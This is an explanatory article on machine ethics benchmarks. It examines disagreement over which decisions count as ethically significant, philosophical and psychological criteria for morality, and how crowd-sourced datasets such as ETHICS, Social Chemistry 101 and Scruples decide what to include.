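# Disagreement over which decisions count as ethical in machine ethics benchmarks

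## Machine ethics, its benchmarks and three kinds of disagreement

Machine ethics is the design and study of machines whose decisions people can judge as ethically better or worse. A care robot makes such a decision when it chooses whether to wake a sleeping patient, and so does a chatbot when it chooses whether to help with a cruel prank. A test of how well machines make these decisions has to contain particular ones. People disagree about which answers are right. They also disagree, though this is less well known, about which decisions have ethical significance, the property that makes a decision a matter for ethical assessment, whatever the right answer is.

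Machine ethics developed where computer science, robotics and moral philosophy overlap. *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, 2026) recounts that logic-based methods dominated the field in the early 2000s and that researchers have lately turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In both periods, researchers mostly built small prototypes to try out a design. Work on the ethics of large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, developed somewhat separately. Researchers in that area usually give a model a written scenario and record what it judges to be right or wrong. This is narrower than testing a machine's conduct, because a chatbot can correctly state that a request is wrong and then carry it out.

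### What a benchmark needs

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Researchers have used *ImageNet*, a large collection of labelled photographs, to compare image recognition systems. A widely used definition, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), also requires a community of researchers to adopt the items and the metric as its shared framework for comparing methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) keeps that requirement and broadens the items to include tests in which people interact with the system.

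A benchmark needs items, a rule that scores each output as a success or a failure and adds up the results, and a standard that its users accept. The standard includes a ground truth, which is the answer the benchmark treats as correct. Ground truth is rarely a problem for photographs, because a picture either contains a giraffe or doesn't, but nothing in ethics is as easy to check.

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found that the field was far from meeting these conditions. They searched eight library databases, followed up related work by hand, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. For more than half of the machines, the designers reported either no evaluation or an informal one, such as a few example scenarios with sensible-looking results. About half of the remaining machines were evaluated with tests and the other half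 with formal proofs. Such a proof shows that a program obeys its specification, which helps only if people already accept the specification.

A test needs a ground truth, and in their survey Tolmeijer and colleagues found that designers had looked for one in lay opinion, expert opinion and the law. Lay opinion varies between cultures, and a majority can be badly wrong, as majorities once were about slavery. Experts in ethics disagree on fundamental questions. The law doesn't cover most of daily life. For example, lying is legal in most contexts, but nobody wants a household machine that constantly lies. Overall, they found that machine ethics had no benchmarks, no specific tasks to implement, few datasets and no consensus on what the correct output would be.

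The first item on that list is out of date. Dennis and colleagues describe several later efforts within machine ethics, including fifteen text-based adventure games with moral annotations and a simulated energy grid in which a program has to distribute power ethically. As far as they know, nobody outside the teams that built these sets uses them, so they have items and scores but no community of users. There are more benchmarks for language models. Agreement on correct output has been harder to reach.

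### Where the test items come from

Builders of ethics benchmarks usually draw on crowds or on moral philosophy. In crowd-sourcing, many people, often ordinary members of the public, supply the scenarios, the answers or both. An opinion survey could become a small crowd-sourced test if a benchmark builder took the most popular answer to each question as correct. In one such survey, Robohub's *Survey* (2016), two researchers described Annie, an elderly woman whose robot looks after her at home and reminds her to take her medicine. One day she refuses to take it. For a range of possible health consequences, readers marked which of several robot responses they considered permissible.

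The philosophical source is the moral dilemma, a choice in which every option faces a serious moral objection and none is agreed to be right. Dennis and colleagues retell one that machine ethicists have used, about two diabetics, Hal and Carla. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without a dose. Carla keeps some in her house, which Hal has no permission to enter. The dilemma is whether he may break in and take it. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) found that many designers use dilemmas as a substitute for validation, counting an implementation as a success if the machine resolves the dilemma in a particular way. He found no settled way to validate the machines objectively.

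Dennis and colleagues (2026) argue that crowd-sourced sets and philosophical dilemmas share a weakness, in that both expose a "lack of community consensus about which decisions have ethical impact". By "ethical impact" they mean the ethical significance of individual decisions. The philosopher James Moor had already used similar words in a broader sense that covers almost any machine. In his scheme, which Tolmeijer and colleagues summarise, a factory robot that takes over a worker's job has an ethical impact even though nothing it does on the assembly line is right or wrong.

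Dennis and colleagues make this claim only in passing, while discussing why benchmarks lack correct answers. The same sentence mentions two other gaps: how to make machines sensitive to differing values, and how to set the numerical utilities that some of them calculate with. They did not review the literature systematically, and they do not count how often benchmark builders disagree about what belongs. COINE's *Program* for a 2026 workshop on multi-agent systems lists the paper as a ten-minute "blue sky" talk. The generalisation about crowds is also loose. Of the language-model benchmarks they describe, one takes its stories from old fables, another uses dilemmas written by GPT-4, and several adapt questionnaires from psychology. In such tests, crowds often supply only the answers to questions that somebody else has picked.

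Their best evidence is a single system, GenEth, which Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson built to learn from examples which of two actions is ethically preferable. The Andersons wanted the ethical component to do all of the machine's reasoning, so they included a robot's readiness for its tasks among the ethical considerations, and readiness governs how often the robot recharges. Dennis and colleagues remark that people would not normally call recharging an ethical decision. The two groups of specialists therefore draw the boundary in different places. The example is slightly awkward because the Andersons' choice followed from the architecture they wanted, and they may have had no particular view on whether recharging is an ethical decision. Still, a test built around GenEth would contain recharging decisions, unlike most other tests.

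At the other extreme are decisions that nobody would classify as moral. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni say that a chess program's choice to open with the Queen's Gambit is not a moral decision under any definition of morality. The hard cases fall between the chess opening and the stolen insulin, as does most of what machines do.

### Three disagreements about one message

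Suppose a woman in her seventies lives alone with a voice assistant that reminds her to take a blood-pressure tablet. One evening she does not confirm that she has taken it. The assistant can message her son or stay silent. Four people say what they think of the choice.

| | Is it an ethical matter? | What counts? | Message the son? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Her health and her privacy | Yes |
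| Ben | Yes | Her health and her privacy | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Her privacy alone | No |
| David | No, it is a notification setting | Convenience | Yes |

Ana and Ben have the familiar kind of moral disagreement. They see the same problem and name the same considerations but weigh them differently, so they reach different verdicts (judgments that an action is right, wrong, permissible or better than another). The dispute over Hal and Carla is like this. Nobody doubts that it is an ethical question, or that a life and someone's property are at stake.

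Ben and Chloe give the same verdict but disagree about the morally salient features of the case, the facts that bear on how anyone should judge it ethically. Ben thinks the health risk matters but is small here. Chloe thinks a competent adult's medicine is her own business, whatever the risk. If the tablet were replaced with insulin, Ben might well change his mind, but Chloe would not. A test that records only their "No" answers leaves out this difference, so its results would poorly predict their answers to the next case.

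Designers of ethical machines disagree in the same way. Dennis and colleagues found that the features these systems take into account vary widely. Most concentrate on health and safety, while some add psychological well-being or privacy. Researchers have begun to test language models' recognition of morally relevant features separately from their verdicts. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to identify morally relevant facts from its ability to weigh the considerations those facts raise. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) leaves out verdicts and checks whether a model keeps picking out the same features of a case after morally irrelevant changes to it.

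Ana and David would press the same button, so a record of their choices would not show that they disagree about whether the decision is ethically significant. They would differ over how the default should be chosen. David would let the manufacturer choose it, much as it chooses the volume of the alarm, while Ana would want someone to ask the woman first.

Novak and Skitka (2025), in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, illustrate this pattern with three hypothetical people who support legal marijuana. One enjoys using it, another goes along with what has become normal in the United States, and a third believes that legalisation is morally right. Only the third holds the position as a moral conviction. The example concerns political attitudes, not the decisions of machines. According to earlier research that they review, people with strong moral convictions are less tolerant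 of those who disagree and less ready to accept an unwelcome result because the procedure was fair. David could live with either setting on the assistant, but Ana might not accept a default that a committee had chosen against her view, even if the committee had followed a fair procedure.

Disagreement over significance could be seen as an extreme case of disagreement over features, but the two affect a test differently. If an ethically significant decision is one with at least one morally salient feature, then David is someone whose list of features is empty. Disputes about significance do often depend on how far along a chain of consequences a person is willing to look. A robot with a flat battery cannot fetch anyone's medicine, so even recharging can seem ethically significant if one follows its consequences far enough. Theories of the moral domain, the set of matters that a person, culture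 or theory treats as moral, address what should settle such cases. But if Ben and Chloe were building a test together, they would include the message to the son and argue about how to score it, whereas David would leave the case out.

### Why the choice of items comes first

A benchmark builder has to choose which decisions to include before anyone can list their features or write down an answer. Disagreement at the later stages leaves evidence. If half the people who judge an item say yes and half say no, the split is in the data, and the builder can report it, ask more people or drop the item. But if someone left a decision out because it did not seem to be an ethical one, it has no recorded answers, and nobody who looks at the finished test can see that it was ever a candidate.

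Choosing which items count as ethical also changes the results, because a benchmark score is normally an average over the items. In an invented test with 80 items about physical safety and 20 about privacy in the home, System A gets 95 per cent of the safety items and 40 per cent of the privacy items right, for a total of 84 out of 100. System B gets 85 per cent and 90 per cent right, for a total of 86. If David removes the privacy items because he considers them notification settings, System A leads by 95 per cent to 85, although neither system has changed and nobody has disputed the verdicts.

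Counting too many decisions as ethical causes a different problem. Restoring all 100 items and adding 100 recharging decisions that any working robot gets right changes the scores to 92 and 93 per cent. Both machines then look good at making ethical decisions, and the gap between their scores is halved.

Keeping to ordinary situations might avoid some disagreement over what is ethical. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that runaway trolleys are rare and that, in many domains, lay people and experts largely agree on what adequate moral behaviour is, so the lack of a ground truth may matter less in practice than in theory. Dennis and colleagues also want tests of basic competence, such as whether a household robot will leave its task to stop a child falling down the stairs. *Cake, death, and trolleys* (Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper with two of the same authors, went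 further and proposed items that are trivial for people, such as a choice between baking the user a cake and killing the user. These items still test a machine, which has no basis for choosing correctly unless someone has taught it the difference.

This is good advice for avoiding disagreement over verdicts, since nobody will argue about the cake or the child on the stairs. But everyday cases also include the recharging robot and the message to the son, where people disagree about whether the decision belongs in an ethics test at all. Dilemmas rarely raise that question, because philosophers choose ones with something grave at stake on both sides. A benchmark builder who replaces dilemmas with everyday cases will probably see fewer disagreements like Ana and Ben's and more like Ana and David's.

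## What makes a decision an ethical one

Ana thinks the message to the son is an ethical matter, and David thinks it is a notification setting. Each must be using some criterion for what counts as ethical, even if neither could state it. Philosophers have proposed many criteria, and psychologists have studied which ones ordinary people use, but neither group has settled on one.

Part of the difficulty is that "morality" has two senses, which Joshua Gert and Bernard Gert call descriptive and normative in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* (2025). In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society, group or person actually endorses, so there are many. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under certain specified conditions, so there is at most one. Neither sense is enough by itself to separate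 moral rules from other rules, because societies also endorse laws and table manners, and rational people might also endorse a nonmoral code of prudence.

### Four criteria

In *Morality, Definition of*, Wong sorts the proposed features of morality into material ones, which concern what a moral judgment is about, and formal ones, which concern how people hold that judgment or what force it has. The first criterion below is material and the other three are formal.

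**Effects on others' interests.** A decision is ethically significant if at least one option would or might benefit or harm someone other than the decider. Gert and Gert report that Thomas Hobbes, John Stuart Mill and most non-religious philosophers in the English-speaking tradition limit morality to behaviour that affects others, directly or indirectly. LaCroix and Luccioni use the same idea to explain why a healthcare robot's decisions may have moral weight and a chess program's do not. The criterion leaves open who counts as "someone" (whether animals do, for instance) and how far to follow indirect effects. For people, it excludes choices that affect only the chooser, such as how to spend a free evening. If a machine has no interests of its own, this exclusion does not apply to it, because any interests its choices affect must be somebody else's.

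One criterion, independence from authority and custom, comes from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel. A person's judgment that an act is wrong is moral if she would still think it wrong without a rule against it, and in other places and times. If her view changes with the rule and the place, the judgment is conventional. Turiel devised this test for judgments, so it needs a small extension to cover decisions. A decision is ethically significant to a person if she thinks at least one option would be wrong in this way.

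The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1990 that an act is morally wrong if and only if it would be rational for the person to feel guilty about it and for others to resent it. On this view, a decision is ethically significant if at least one of the options would be wrong in this sense. Someone who loses a chess game through a careless move may be annoyed with herself, but guilt would be out of place. For a machine, one has to ask either whether it would be rational to blame its makers or operators, or whether it would be rational for a person who had done the same thing to feel guilty.

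R. M. Hare and several other mid-twentieth-century philosophers held that a principle is moral for a person if she treats it as overriding, meaning that she gives it priority whenever it conflicts with her other principles. A decision is ethically significant to her if such a principle bears on it. The principle can be about anything, so purity or loyalty may matter more to some people than avoiding harm. Many philosophers hold a stronger, normative version, in which reason requires everyone to put morality first. Others deny this. Henry Sidgwick despaired of showing that reason requires people to choose morality over self-interest, and Philippa Foot seems to have thought that some people might have no reason to act morally. If they are right, other considerations can outweigh moral ones.

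### How ethical theories differ on scope

Act-consequentialists hold that an act is right if no alternative would have better consequences. Every choice has consequences, so they can assess every choice. J. J. C. Smart, who defended this view, thought of ethics as the study of how it is most rational to behave, which includes everything a rational person decides.

An act-consequentialist ranks options by their expected value for everyone they affect. The stake of a decision is the difference in expected value between the best and worst options. For two chess openings, the stake is usually zero. For a robot deciding when to recharge, it is small but not zero. If charging an hour later adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a patient who has fallen will wait for help, the stake is one ten-thousandth of the harm of that wait. An act-consequentialist building a benchmark would need to set a minimum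 stake to keep the test to a reasonable size, but act-consequentialism does not specify one.

Many other theories leave most options morally indifferent. In Bernard Gert's own theory, for example, morality forbids causing harm without adequate justification and encourages charity but does not require it. Gert and Smart would agree about most killings and most lies, but they would disagree about someone who spends an ordinary day harming nobody when she could always be doing more good. Gert would say she has done nothing that needs justifying, whereas Smart would say she has probably chosen the worse option many times.

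Some theories extend the moral domain beyond decisions that affect other people. On one reading of Immanuel Kant, people have duties to themselves, so failing to develop one's talents is a moral matter even if it affects nobody else. Virtue ethics, which starts from good and bad character, extends the moral domain beyond decisions. A test made up of decisions would miss vices that need not lead to any action, such as malice and cynicism, the examples given by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

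### What people treat as moral

Lawrence Kohlberg, like Jean Piaget before him, thought that young children understand all rules in the same way, as things that adults impose and enforce. From the 1970s, his student Turiel and Turiel's collaborators tested this by interviewing children about short stories. In some stories, a child hits another or pushes someone off a swing. In others, a child wears pyjamas to school or calls the teacher by her first name. The interviewers asked whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, whether it would be wrong in another school or country, and why.

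Most children distinguished the two kinds of story by their fourth birthday. They thought hitting was wrong whatever the teacher said, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas was wrong only where a rule forbade it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2022), Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich call this a major achievement in the study of child development and note that researchers have found the same pattern in several countries and religions. Turiel also claimed that the acts people judge in the moral way are those involving harm, injustice or violations of rights. That claim has been much more controversial.

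In 1987 the anthropologist Richard Shweder and two colleagues challenged Turiel's use of harm to separate moral wrongs from breaches of custom. They compared Hindus living near a temple in Bhubaneswar, India, with Christians and Jews in Chicago. Both groups thought it morally wrong to kick a sleeping dog. Only the Indian participants objected to a son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father's death, and they considered this a serious moral wrong rather than a breach of custom. Turiel's group replied that the Indian participants saw a victim, because they believed the son's meal would deny his father's soul salvation. If so, both groups might be using the same criterion with different beliefs about who gets hurt.

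Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tested this reply by asking people whether anyone was hurt. They interviewed 360 adults and children of higher and lower social class, in twelve groups of 30, in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Porto Alegre and Recife. In the stories, which were offensive but had no obvious victim, a woman cuts up her old national flag to clean the bathroom, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it, and (for adults only) a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. Participants said whether the person should be stopped or punished, and whether it would be all right for one country to have the custom and another not to. Someone who said that one of the countries had a bad custom was universalising the judgment.

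The table shows how often adults universalised. The last two columns include only cases where the participant had said that nobody was harmed and that seeing the act would bother them.

| City | Lower class, all cases | University students, all cases | Lower class, harmless but bothersome | University students, harmless but bothersome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 70% | 26% | 76% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre | 64% | 29% | 79% | 28% |
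| Philadelphia | 63% | 14% | 60% | 10% |

Class made more difference than city, and the gap remained after excluding cases where someone saw a victim. The groups also seemed to use different criteria. In the four most permissive groups, whether people saw harm in an act matched whether they thought it wrong everywhere in 66 per cent of cases, while whether the act bothered them matched in 55 per cent. In the seven groups that moralised most, harm matched in 56 per cent of cases and being bothered in 70 per cent.

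The study has weaknesses. The higher-class adults were students, and the researchers recruited the others in varied ways, including at a night school in Recife and outside a McDonald's in Philadelphia. All the higher-class participants in Philadelphia were white and all the lower-class ones were Black, so the effects of class and race cannot be separated there. Turiel's group also rejects the question about punishment because people punish breaches of convention too, and the data support this objection. Among the Philadelphia students, 62 per cent wanted a boy who ignored his school's uniform rule to be stopped or punished, but only 7 per cent thought the act was wrong everywhere. The percentages in the table come from the question about other countries, so this objection does not apply to them. However, Haidt and his co-authors never asked whether the acts would be wrong if an authority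 allowed them, which is half of Turiel's test.

Machery and Stich describe two studies, from 2016 and 2020, in which Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked about both harm and authority. Many participants described acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag as harmless but still judged them as they would moral violations. The two parts of Turiel's test have also given different results for religious rules. In 1993, Larry Nucci and Turiel found that Orthodox Jewish children thought some of their religious rules did not depend on any authority, but did not think those rules applied to everyone.

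Other results suggest that people moralise acts they perceive as harmful. Shaun Nichols found that people condemned a dinner guest who spat in his water before drinking it, even if the host allowed it, which Nichols attributed to disgust. When Edward Royzman and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2009, 71 per cent of participants said the act negatively affected the other guests, and these participants were more likely to condemn it despite the host's permission. Royzman and colleagues (2011) report that perceived harm was also the best predictor of who moralised incest between siblings. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) argue more generally that people judge an act immoral when they perceive someone harming a vulnerable victim, and that people who condemn apparently harmless wrongs do see harm in them.

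Haidt went on to develop the main rival, Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral judgment into the domains of harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In this theory, eating a forbidden food can be a moral matter even if nobody sees a victim. The choice of theory affects which items go into a test. Dennis and colleagues describe MoralBench, a language model benchmark with items adapted from Moral Foundations questionnaires. Builders who followed Schein and Gray would probably have looked for items with a victim.

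People moralise some acts that do no obvious harm. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, looked for the reverse, harmful acts that people do not treat as moral violations. They pointed out that Turiel-style studies had used only playground harms, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. In their online survey, 1,635 adults each read two versions of one scenario. Only 5 per cent said that a teacher could spank a disruptive pupil when the law and the school's principal forbade spanking, but 44 per cent said so when both allowed it. Approval of a sergeant physically abusing commando trainees in mock interrogations rose from 9 to 58 per cent when the military permitted it. Answers also varied with place, as 74 per cent accepted eating dead relatives at a funeral in a foreign culture, but only 56 per cent accepted it in northern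 California.

These shifts are large, but many people did not change their answers. A majority still objected to the spanking when it was legal, and 86 per cent objected to pulling hair when nobody had prohibited it. Permission may also change the act itself, since a trainee who joins a unit where mock interrogations are official policy has some idea of what to expect. The order of the two versions affected the answers in most scenarios, and the researchers could not explain why. Paulo Sousa and two colleagues published a critique, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. The survey is good evidence that Turiel's test gives mixed results beyond playground scenarios, but weaker evidence that people do not distinguish the moral from the conventional at all.

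### Whether the moral domain has a natural boundary

In *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, Stich (2018) argues that philosophers tried for decades to separate moral judgments from other normative ones and failed, that psychologists later failed at the same task, and that there is no well-motivated way to draw the line. Machery, in work with Ron Mallon, has also questioned the moral/conventional distinction. In their joint encyclopedia entry, Machery and Stich are more cautious. They report that none of the formal criteria came close to general acceptance among philosophers, but they leave open whether some version of Turiel's test identifies moral judgments.

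Machery and Stich's history of the debate describes a study that supports the sceptical case. In 1991, Turiel and two colleagues asked American students about incest. Many thought it wrong in every country, regardless of the law, which made it a moral matter by Turiel's own test. But they typically justified this by appealing to custom or the natural order rather than to harm, justice or rights. The researchers decided to reserve the word "moral" for more typical cases, which Machery and Stich read as a choice of terminology. If so, the researchers drew the boundary of morality themselves when the students' judgments and justifications pointed to different answers.

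Criteria can also conflict when philosophers use one to test another. Nichols objected to Gibbard's account, which holds that moral judgments are about guilt, by arguing that children make moral judgments by age four but do not understand guilt until about seven. The evidence that four-year-olds make moral judgments is that they pass Turiel's test. A defender of Gibbard's account can reply that they are not yet making moral judgments.

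The philosopher Victor Kumar defends a boundary by arguing that moral judgment may be a natural kind, like water or gold. Scientists identify a natural kind by starting with clear examples and looking for properties that reliably occur together, and a few exceptions don't disprove the category. This defence would work if people tended to judge harm wrong regardless of authority or place, in adult cases as well as playground ones, but Kelly and colleagues dispute that they do. Another defence, which Royzman and two colleagues suggested in 2014, is that some exceptions come from poor reasoning. People with low scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture that had agreed to allow it. The researchers speculated that this could explain the class differences in the Brazilian and American interviews, but they did not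 compare social classes, so their explanation is untested.

An article in the journal *Mind*, also titled *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, accepts that the usual accounts of the distinction, which rely on form or content, face serious difficulties. It proposes instead that moral and conventional judgments differ in the role social practices play in grounding them. For example, the judgment that people should drive on the left rests on a social practice in a way that a judgment against torture does not.

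Gert and Gert defend only the normative sense. The things people regard as food have little in common, and some aren't digestible, but there could still be a good theory of what it would be rational to regard as food. Similarly, the codes people call moral might have little in common while the code rational people would endorse has a clear boundary. This is a fair point against anyone who infers from psychology that morality itself has no boundary. It is less useful to a benchmark builder, who would first have to know which code rational people would endorse.

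The psychologist Audun Dahl argued in 2023 that researchers do not need the correct definition of "moral", as long as each states clearly which one they are using. His own definition covers concerns that people regard as obligatory and that involve others' welfare, rights, fairness or justice. Stich could accept this as a research policy, because a definition adopted for convenience does not need to match a natural boundary.

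### Four ordinary decisions

The criteria are easier to compare on specific cases, such as a chess program choosing an opening, a woman in a block of flats running a blender at 5am before an early shift, a care robot choosing when to recharge, and a man eating a steak.

| Decision | Affects others' interests? | Wrong whatever the rule or custom? | Guilt or blame fitting? | Overriding importance? |
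|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess opening | No | No | No | No |
| Blender at 5am | Yes | Disputed | Yes, mildly | Rarely |
| Robot recharging | Indirectly | Only if it endangers someone | Only if someone foreseeably suffers | Rarely |
| Eating meat | Yes, if animals count | Yes, for many vegetarians | Disputed | Yes, for many vegetarians |

The choice of chess opening meets none of the four criteria, as LaCroix and Luccioni would expect, but some moral theories can still count it as an ethical decision. For example, if the program were playing a discouraged child, an act-consequentialist could prefer a gentle opening to a crushing one.

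The blender case shows most clearly how the criteria differ, because people can agree on the facts. The neighbour wakes up, so the decision affects someone else's interests, and a little resentment seems fair. But hardly anyone treats a neighbour's last hour of sleep as overriding, and most people would put getting to work on time first. Turiel's test could give either result, since one person will say that the neighbour loses the same sleep whether or not the building has a noise rule, and another will say that people who move into a building without quiet hours have no complaint.

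On most nights, nobody would blame anyone for when a care robot recharged. But if it regularly recharged at the hour when a patient needs help getting to the bathroom, the family would reasonably blame the care home or the manufacturer. The Andersons' GenEth also covers the uneventful nights, which other specialists would leave out of an ethics test.

People who share a criterion can still disagree about whether eating meat is an ethical decision. Two people who both think that ethics is about others' interests will classify eating a steak differently if only one of them counts the cow's interests. Under the overriding-importance criterion, the answer depends on the eater, since the same meal may be a matter of taste for one person and of principle for another.

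### Why no inclusion rule is neutral

A benchmark's inclusion rule is whatever its builder uses, stated or unstated, to choose which decisions go into the test. The rule is neutral if people with different reasonable criteria for which decisions count as ethical could all accept both what it includes and what it leaves out.

1. An ethics benchmark has a limited number of items, so its builder needs an inclusion rule.
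2. Every such rule applies some criterion of ethical significance, or lets other people apply theirs.
3. Reasonable criteria classify some ordinary decisions differently.
4. Nobody has shown that one of these criteria is correct in a way that supporters of the others would have to accept.
5. Therefore, no inclusion rule now available is neutral.

If two criteria pick out different sets of decisions as ethical, no single list can match both. Gert and Gert say it is unsurprising that AI has no widely shared benchmarks for moral alignment, since there is no widely shared definition of morality. They cite a 2023 survey of nearly 100 papers on morality in language technology, in which Karina Vida and two colleagues found that researchers often leave it unclear whether they are describing people's moral views or taking a moral position themselves.

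Sampling at random from everything a machine decides doesn't avoid the second premise. For a care robot, the sample would consist mostly of routine choices about movement and power, and calling it an ethics test would mean accepting that every decision is ethically significant, which is roughly the act-consequentialist's position. Asking the public to choose the items doesn't avoid the premise either, because contributors bring their own criteria. Given the gap between students and poorer adults in Philadelphia, two builders who recruited from different parts of one city could end up with different moral domains.

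The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. If Kumar is right that moral judgment is a natural kind, psychologists may one day be able to say with some authority which judgments are moral. But this would only partly solve the builder's problem. The builder might learn that Ana made a moral judgment about the message to the son and David made a judgment of convenience, and would still have to decide whether to include the message.

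A more serious reply is that the criteria classify the cases that matter most in the same way. As Gert and Gert point out, nobody thinks it is justified to injure or kill someone to pay for a fantastic holiday, and people overlook how much they agree because they rarely discuss what is uncontroversial. Every society's morality includes some concern about harm to at least some people. In the Brazilian and American interviews, the most common response in all twelve groups was that pushing a child off a swing is wrong everywhere and that someone should stop or punish it. Only half of the students in Recife thought it was wrong everywhere, but agreement was still far wider than for the flag or the dog.

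A builder could therefore include only decisions that all reasonable criteria count as ethical. Few people would object to the items in such a test, though they could object to what was missing. The blender decision would be left out because it fails the overriding-importance criterion, even though the neighbour's interests are plainly at stake. Whether that is a fault depends on what the builder claims the test measures. A benchmark of whether machines avoid seriously injuring people can omit the blender without taking a position on whether that decision counts as ethical. If the builder calls the same items a benchmark of ethical behaviour, the omission implies that a machine's other decisions don't count as ethical ones or don't matter much. A care robot might pass that benchmark yet never face any of its cases at work, where it decides every day when to recharge and whom to tell about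 a missed tablet.

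## How crowd-sourced datasets decide what counts as ethical

Builders of crowd-sourced ethics datasets decide what counts as ethical through their choices about where to find situations, what to tell the people who write about them, which labels to allow, which items to discard and how to combine the remaining answers. They seldom state a rule for what to include. Annotators, the paid workers or volunteers who label the items, usually see a situation only after someone else has treated it as an ethical one.

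*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset for testing whether a language model can predict widely shared moral judgments. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected everyday rules of behaviour. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) gathered personal stories and votes from an internet forum. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) merged several datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank and used it to train Delphi, a language model that gives a moral judgment on any act a user types in.

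| Dataset | Size | Source of the situations | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Over 130,000 examples | Paid writers, plus one Reddit forum | Scenarios and labels |
| Social Chemistry 101 | 104,000 situations, 292,000 rules | Reddit, an advice column, short stories | Rules of behaviour and labels |
| Scruples | 32,766 anecdotes, 626,714 judgments | One Reddit forum | Votes on who was in the wrong |
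| Commonsense Norm Bank | 1.7 million judgments | Earlier datasets | Judgments, recast as questions and answers |

The models these teams tested are long out of date, but the test items are still in use. MMLU, a broad exam for language models, includes material from ETHICS, and most of the Norm Bank comes from Social Chemistry 101. Delphi was a research demonstration, and most researchers in this area now test general-purpose language models instead.

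### Choosing a source

Lourie and colleagues took their anecdotes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe something they have done, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other members vote in the comments. The posters in effect decide what the dataset includes, because a decision enters it only if it troubled somebody enough to ask strangers about it. Lourie and colleagues chose the forum over fiction and non-fiction because both tend to misrepresent the situations people actually meet. They also avoided paying people to write anecdotes, since paid writers often leave patterns in their wording that a model can exploit.

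This source has the advantage of keeping the researchers' own theories of morality out of the selection, but it leaves out decisions that nobody thought to question. The forum would have heard about the missed blood-pressure tablet only from someone like Ana, because David would have had nothing to ask. Lourie and colleagues sorted the actions by topic and found that many involved family, friends and romantic partners, while some involved shops and workplaces. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of 45 datasets, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues add that platforms like Reddit overrepresent young men in North America.

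Forbes and colleagues drew on a wider range of sources: 32,000 situations from a Reddit forum for confessions, 30,000 from the forum that Scruples uses, 12,000 from the American advice column Dear Abby and 30,000 from ROCStories, a collection of short stories about everyday life. They kept only the titles from the forums and the column, so a typical situation is a single line, such as "banning my ex from my Spotify account". They searched the stories for pronouns and certain nouns, and kept sentences that seemed to mention two people.

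That search crudely applies the criterion that ethics concerns effects on others. It included a story about a woman who wears slippers to protect her feet from Jason's toys. It would tend to miss a story about someone facing a temptation alone, or about a person wasting a talent, which Kant might have considered a moral matter.

### Telling people what to write

Hendrycks and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write most of the ETHICS dataset. Its five parts cover justice, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. For the short commonsense items, each worker wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator's action is "not clearly wrong". The researchers avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

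Only the first half of the instruction requires the writer to think of something with ethical significance, because an act can be "not clearly wrong" if it is admirable, debatable, or unrelated to ethics. One of the resulting items is about a passenger who takes a passport onto a plane. However, Hendrycks and colleagues required the two scenarios to have similar wording, which should keep many of the harmless ones close to some recognisable wrong.

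Forbes and colleagues gave workers a situation and asked them to write one to five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind, as if teaching a five-year-old the basics of acceptable conduct. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgment of it. For a situation about telling a husband not to buy his dream boat, the guidelines listed "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" as an acceptable rule and "Boats are expensive", which contains no judgment, as an unacceptable one.

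Forbes and colleagues state the assumption behind this format, which is that any situation will evoke at least one such rule in the reader's mind. Workers could skip a situation that was too simple, vague or confusing, or that contained adult or disturbing material. They had no box for a situation that was clear but raised no question of good or bad behaviour. For example, workers given a story sentence about people who were unsure of something and started asking friends wrote rules such as "It's okay to ask your friends about something you need to know".

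### Labels with no way to opt out

The commonsense part of ETHICS has two labels, wrong and not wrong. Scruples has five, which correspond to the forum's voting codes. In Lourie and colleagues' development sample, 54.4 per cent of the votes blamed someone other than the story's author, 29.8 per cent blamed the author, 8.9 per cent blamed nobody, 4.8 per cent blamed everybody and 2.1 per cent asked for more information. A reader who thinks a story isn't an ethical matter has to vote "nobody", as does a reader who thinks it is a serious ethical matter in which everyone behaved well.

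The coding can also add blame that voters didn't intend. In one anecdote, a man tells a door-to-door salesperson that he isn't interested and shuts the door, which a friend thought was rude. All seven voters chose the forum's code for "not the asshole", which the dataset records as seven judgments that the salesperson was in the wrong. Some of the voters may have meant only that the man had done nothing bad.

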